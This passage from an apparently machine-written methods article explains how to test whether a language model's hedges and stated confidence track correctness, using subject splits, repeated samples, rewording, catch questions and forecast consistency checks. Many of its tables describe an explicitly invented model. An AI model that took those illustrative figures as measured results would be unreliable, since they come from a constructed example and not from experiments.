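If the model hedged at random within each subject, we would expect about 212 hedged wrong answers (52 × 0.10 + 108 × 0.25 + 360 × 0.50). The pooled phi would then be 0.24, and shuffling the hedges within subjects would mostly give values from 0.20 to 0.28. The observed phi of 0.36 is well above this range, so the hedges carry information about individual questions. But differences between subjects alone account for about two thirds of the observed value.

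Cacioli's validity screen would also pass the pooled data, but it would rate medicine alone Invalid, because the model hedges on 90% of its right answers there. The tester should therefore screen each subject separately, which requires enough errors in each. Even geography has 40 errors, above the minimum of 35 for certifying blanket confidence.

The next step controls for the wording of the questions. A text-only classifier, trained on other questions, sorts the chemistry questions into a risky-looking half and a safe-looking half. In the risky half, the model hedges on 36 of 70 wrong answers and 37 of 130 right ones, a difference of 0.23. In the safe half, it hedges on 12 of 30 wrong answers and 23 of 170 right ones, a difference of 0.26. The hedges therefore add some information about whether an answer is wrong to what the classifier can infer from the text.

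If a difficulty score is available, Pishehvar and colleagues recommend using both the score itself and the error rate on other questions of similar difficulty as baselines. The second baseline can capture an error rate that rises and then falls as difficulty increases, but it adds noise when there are few similar questions. They compare a signal with whichever baseline does better.

### A tree for whether and how strongly to hedge

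The medicine result so far ignores the strength of the hedges. Tree models from survey research can separate the decision to hedge from the choice of a strong or mild one. The closest published model is in *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021), where raters first decide whether to respond and then choose the direction and strength of their answer. For hedging, let d be the chance of hedging at all and s the chance that a hedge is strong:

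- P(no hedge) = 1 − d
- P(mild hedge) = d × (1 − s)
- P(strong hedge) = d × s

| Subject | d, wrong answers | d, right answers | s, wrong answers | s, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Medicine | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% |

In medicine, the presence of a hedge is formulaic, but its strength helps predict whether the answer is wrong. Of the 162 medical answers with a strong hedge, 108 are wrong (67%), compared with 92 of the other 238 (39%). In geography and chemistry, the presence of a hedge helps predict whether the answer is wrong, but the model's choice between "probably" and "I'm not certain" does not.

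A full tree model would estimate how much d and s depend on the language model's general habits and how much on the item. This separation is less reliable for hedges than for survey answers. In a survey, someone who favours extreme options picks both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", so the habit can be distinguished from an opinion. A hedging scale runs in only one direction, so a habit of hedging strongly looks the same as having stronger doubts.

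In *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023) demonstrated a related problem. They simulated people whose ratings depended only on the trait being measured, then fitted a tree model that allowed for an extreme response style. The model detected such a style even though the data contained none, and the error grew as the answers shifted towards one end of the scale. Language models' stated confidence is usually concentrated at the top of its scale, where this risk is greatest. Letting the trait influence both decisions in the tree reduced the error.

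*Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) advises researchers to look at the answer frequencies before fitting such a model. Step 2 of the proposed procedure is to look at these frequencies.

### Comparison with samples and with other models

For step 4, the tester asks the model each chemistry question ten more times and counts how many samples agree with the original answer.

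| Chemistry answers | Hedged, of those that are wrong | Hedged, of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 samples agree | 5 of 50 (10%) | 26 of 260 (10%) |
| Fewer than 8 agree | 43 of 50 (86%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

The hedges follow the model's intrinsic confidence closely. Among answers it gives equally consistently, the model hedges on right and wrong ones at the same rate. Of the 52 unhedged chemistry errors, 45 are answers the model gives nearly every time. The model has a false belief in these cases, so its failure to hedge isn't a sign of formulaic doubt.

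In medicine, the model hedges on 180 of 200 settled answers and 180 of 200 unsettled ones, which confirms that whether it hedges does not depend on how certain it is. But 126 of the hedges on unsettled answers are strong, compared with 36 of those on settled answers.

Token probabilities can replace repeated samples, but the tester must compute them with the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang computed the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The probability predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence rating. The stated confidence, which they kept fixed, had an AUROC of 0.70, so the choice of prompt determined whether token probability or stated confidence looked better.

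To measure population difficulty, the tester has eight other models answer the chemistry questions, then looks only at the 300 questions that the model under test got right. The model hedged on 32 (40%) of the 80 questions that at least half of the other models missed, and on 28 (13%) of the remaining 220. Many of its apparent false alarms were therefore on questions hard for other models too.

### Changing the wording and the answer

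If the model hedges on medicine questions because of their medical language, it should hedge less when that language is removed. The tester takes 100 medicine questions about how drugs work and rewrites them as chemistry questions, with no mention of patients or treatment. The model gets 50 right in either form, but the number of hedges falls from 90 to 35. When the tester simply rephrases 100 chemistry questions, the number only changes from 27 to 29. This is stronger evidence of formulaic hedging than the hedge rates by subject, because both versions of the medicine questions test the same facts.

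The tester changes the answer by showing the model the reference answer to a chemistry question in one conversation and another model's wrong answer in a second, then asking for its confidence in each. The tester puts each answer in the user's message because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher ratings to answers presented as their own. Over 100 questions, the model rates the right answer higher 70 times, rates both the same 20 times, and rates the wrong answer higher 10 times. Counting each tie as half a success, the model's success rate is 80%.

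Real models have done much worse. In Kim and Kang's version of this test, the reference answer had a higher rating than the wrong answer in 32% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 22%. The same calculation gives a score of only 55%. Average confidence fell to 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question, so the ratings could vary. The wrong answers should therefore be plausible, because absurd ones make the test too easy.

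The right and wrong answers should also be written in the same form. On trivia questions, Kim and Kang found that confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a right answer than for the first accepted alternative listed. A tester who compared a familiar right answer with an oddly written wrong one could therefore mistake an effect of spelling for an effect of correctness. Their test, too, used stated confidence, so the result may not hold for the model's hedges in prose.

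### Fresh questions

Small samples can produce convincing results by chance. Pishehvar and colleagues first found AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63 for a signal on 15 questions, but only 0.50 to 0.53 on 100 questions of the same type. By contrast, their result for semantic entropy on school word problems barely changed, from 0.871 on 250 problems to 0.863 on 150 others.

The invented model answers another 400 questions in each subject. In geography it hedges on 13 of 42 wrong answers and 36 of 358 right ones, a difference of 0.21. The difference is 0.31 in chemistry (51 of 98 and 63 of 302) and 0.02 in medicine (184 of 203 and 175 of 197). All three differences are within the intervals from the first run.

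The new questions matter most for the pattern in the strength of the medical hedges, because the tester noticed it only after dividing the data in several ways. The pattern appears again in the new questions, where 107 of the 184 hedges on wrong answers are strong (58%), compared with 56 of the 175 on right answers (32%).

The verdict therefore differs by subject. In geography and chemistry, the model's hedges are content-sensitive but crude, and in chemistry the model fails to hedge on the wrong answers it gives consistently. In medicine, its hedges are formulaic, but their strength is still informative.

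### What share of the hedges comes from habit

The procedure so far shows whether hedges vary with the item, but it doesn't give the size of the formulaic part. A two-part model does. Suppose that a share h of the model's responses comes from a fixed habit, which produces a hedge with probability g whatever the question. The other responses depend on the item, and these include a hedge on item i with probability q_i. Then

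P(hedge on item i) = h × g + (1 − h) × q_i

Researchers who study perception face a similar problem, because people sometimes respond without attending to the stimulus. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that these lapses are impossible to identify individually, but they limit performance even when the task is very easy. A person who guesses on 5% of trials in a two-choice task will level off at 97.5% correct. Researchers can estimate the lapse rate from that ceiling or by including very easy "catch trials".

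The equivalent for hedging is to add 100 elementary questions that the model always answers correctly and 100 questions about things that don't exist. If responses that depend on the item never hedge on the elementary questions and always hedge on the impossible ones, the hedge rates for the two sets are h × g and h × g + (1 − h), respectively. The difference between them is 1 − h.

| Subject | Hedges on elementary questions | Hedges on impossible questions | Habit share h | Habit's hedge rate g |
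|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Medicine | 88 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.92 = 0.96 |

In chemistry, about a fifth of the decisions whether to hedge come from habit, compared with about nine tenths in medicine. With 100 questions at each extreme, the margin of error is 7 or 8 percentage points.

Ordinary questions can't provide this estimate. In chemistry, the model hedged on 10% of settled answers and 86% of unsettled ones. A habit share of 0.20 reproduces these rates if the remaining responses hedge on 5% of settled answers and all unsettled ones. A habit share of zero also reproduces them if the remaining responses hedge at the observed rates. Choosing between the two explanations requires assumptions about the extreme questions.

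Those assumptions may be wrong. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on an experiment's easiest stimuli may come from poor perception, so it counts as lapses only the errors that remain when the performance curve has levelled off. Similarly, a hedge on an elementary question might reflect real doubt. The tester should make the questions progressively easier and check that the hedge rate stops falling.

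Statisticians have built more general versions of the two-part model for surveys. *Hierarchical Marginal Models with Latent Uncertainty* (Colombi, Giordano and colleagues, 2016) treats each answer as either "aware" or the product of a response style, and response-style answers are independent of the person's other answers. Two questions with three possible answers each produce nine combinations and therefore eight independent frequencies, but the unrestricted model has 11 unknowns, even if the response style's distribution is known. Requiring a uniform association between the aware answers reduces the unknowns to eight, the most that the data can support. Background information about the respondents can also help.

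A tester could use two wordings of each question in place of two survey questions. But a language model that habitually hedges at rare names would hedge on both wordings, and the mixture model would classify this as awareness. No mixture model can separate a formula from sensitivity to content if the formula's trigger always coincides with difficulty. The tester has to include questions where the trigger appears without the difficulty, such as questions about rare names that the language model knows well.

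For stated confidence, the habit might be a number the model overuses instead of a hedge. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires* (2019) describes a "shelter effect", in which an extra share of answers goes to one fallback category. This effect could represent a surplus of answers at 95, provided that the model would have given 95 less often if its answers had depended on the content of each item.

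### From results to a diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Levels of doubt | Sensitivity within subjects | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Almost every answer is stated with the same high confidence | None | The model also expresses no doubt about impossible questions |
| Blanket hedging | Almost every answer has a hedge | None | The model also hedges on questions that it always gets right |
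| Hedging by subject | Hedge rates differ greatly between subjects | None or very little, despite a pooled correlation | Hedges disappear when the wording no longer suggests the subject |
| Crude but informative scale | Two or three levels cover almost all answers | Clear | Doubt changes with the answer, and the pattern repeats on new questions |
| Faithful but mistaken doubt | Any | Often weak | Hedges follow agreement between samples, and most errors without a hedge are ones that the model repeats |

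Results from two models fit the first row. Cacioli reports that Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of general-knowledge questions, with an AUROC of 0.498. Qwen1.5-7B used at most six confidence values on any of ten question sets, and its average AUROC was 0.501. DeepSeek-R1's results resemble the second row in the keep-or-withdraw test but not when it states its confidence as a number, so a diagnosis applies only to the way of asking that produced it.

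A model can also fit more than one row, as the invented one does, and the remedies differ by row. Asking in another way may help with blanket confidence or blanket hedging, and a crude scale may only need its levels translated into success rates. Neither remedy would correct a false belief that the model repeats every time.

### Testing without an answer key

Some questions, such as forecasts of future events, have no answer key yet, and contested moral questions may never have one. Without a key, the tester can still count levels of doubt, compare doubt with agreement between samples, change the wording or the answer, and compute the robustness, stability and sensitivity scores of Xia and colleagues. Population difficulty requires a key. Disagreement among models can partly replace it, but does not reveal mistakes that the models share.

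Logical relations provide further tests. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for probabilities of related events. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, for example, and a paraphrase should not change the forecast. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event given probability p and its negation given n, the profit is

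−2 ln [√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)]

If the forecasts are 50% and 60%, this comes to 0.010. If they are 89% and 1%, it is 0.057, although both totals are ten points from 100%. A ten-point error matters more when an event is almost certain or almost impossible.

A formula can pass many of these checks. A forecaster that always gives 50% satisfies seven of the study's ten rules, including those for negation and paraphrase. It fails the rule for conditional events, which requires the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of P and Q. Here the product is 0.25, but the forecast for P and Q is 0.5. The tester should therefore include rules like this one and check that the forecasts vary.

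The more consistent forecasters in the study tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, including the one for conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules gave little indication of accuracy. These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a consistent forecast is more likely to be right than an inconsistent one from the same model. Adjusting forecasts to satisfy particular rules improved neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other rules.

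A tester can also check whether a model acts on its doubt, but this is weak evidence of whether its answers are correct. In Kumaran's experiments with models that did not reason at length, whether a model later kept its answer explained 11% to 48% of the variation in its confidence labels, and the answer's correctness explained at most 5%. Without an answer key, a tester could easily mistake a strong link between confidence and decisions for evidence of knowledge.

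None of these tests can measure calibration or show whether an answer the model gives consistently is correct. For forecasts, the tester should save the predictions and grade them once the outcomes are known. It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecast of 60% was reasonable, because a single outcome can't show this.

For moral questions, human disagreement can serve as a standard. Suppose a model uses the phrase "this is a complex issue" in its answers to 95 of 100 contested questions. If it also uses the phrase for 90 of 100 questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong, the phrase is close to a formula. If it uses the phrase for only 10 of them, its expressed uncertainty tracks human disagreement. That would not make the uncertainty justified, because a widely shared moral view can be mistaken. The negation rule is also less reliable for moral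 questions, since someone who thinks a moral question has no true answer could consistently give low confidence to both sides.
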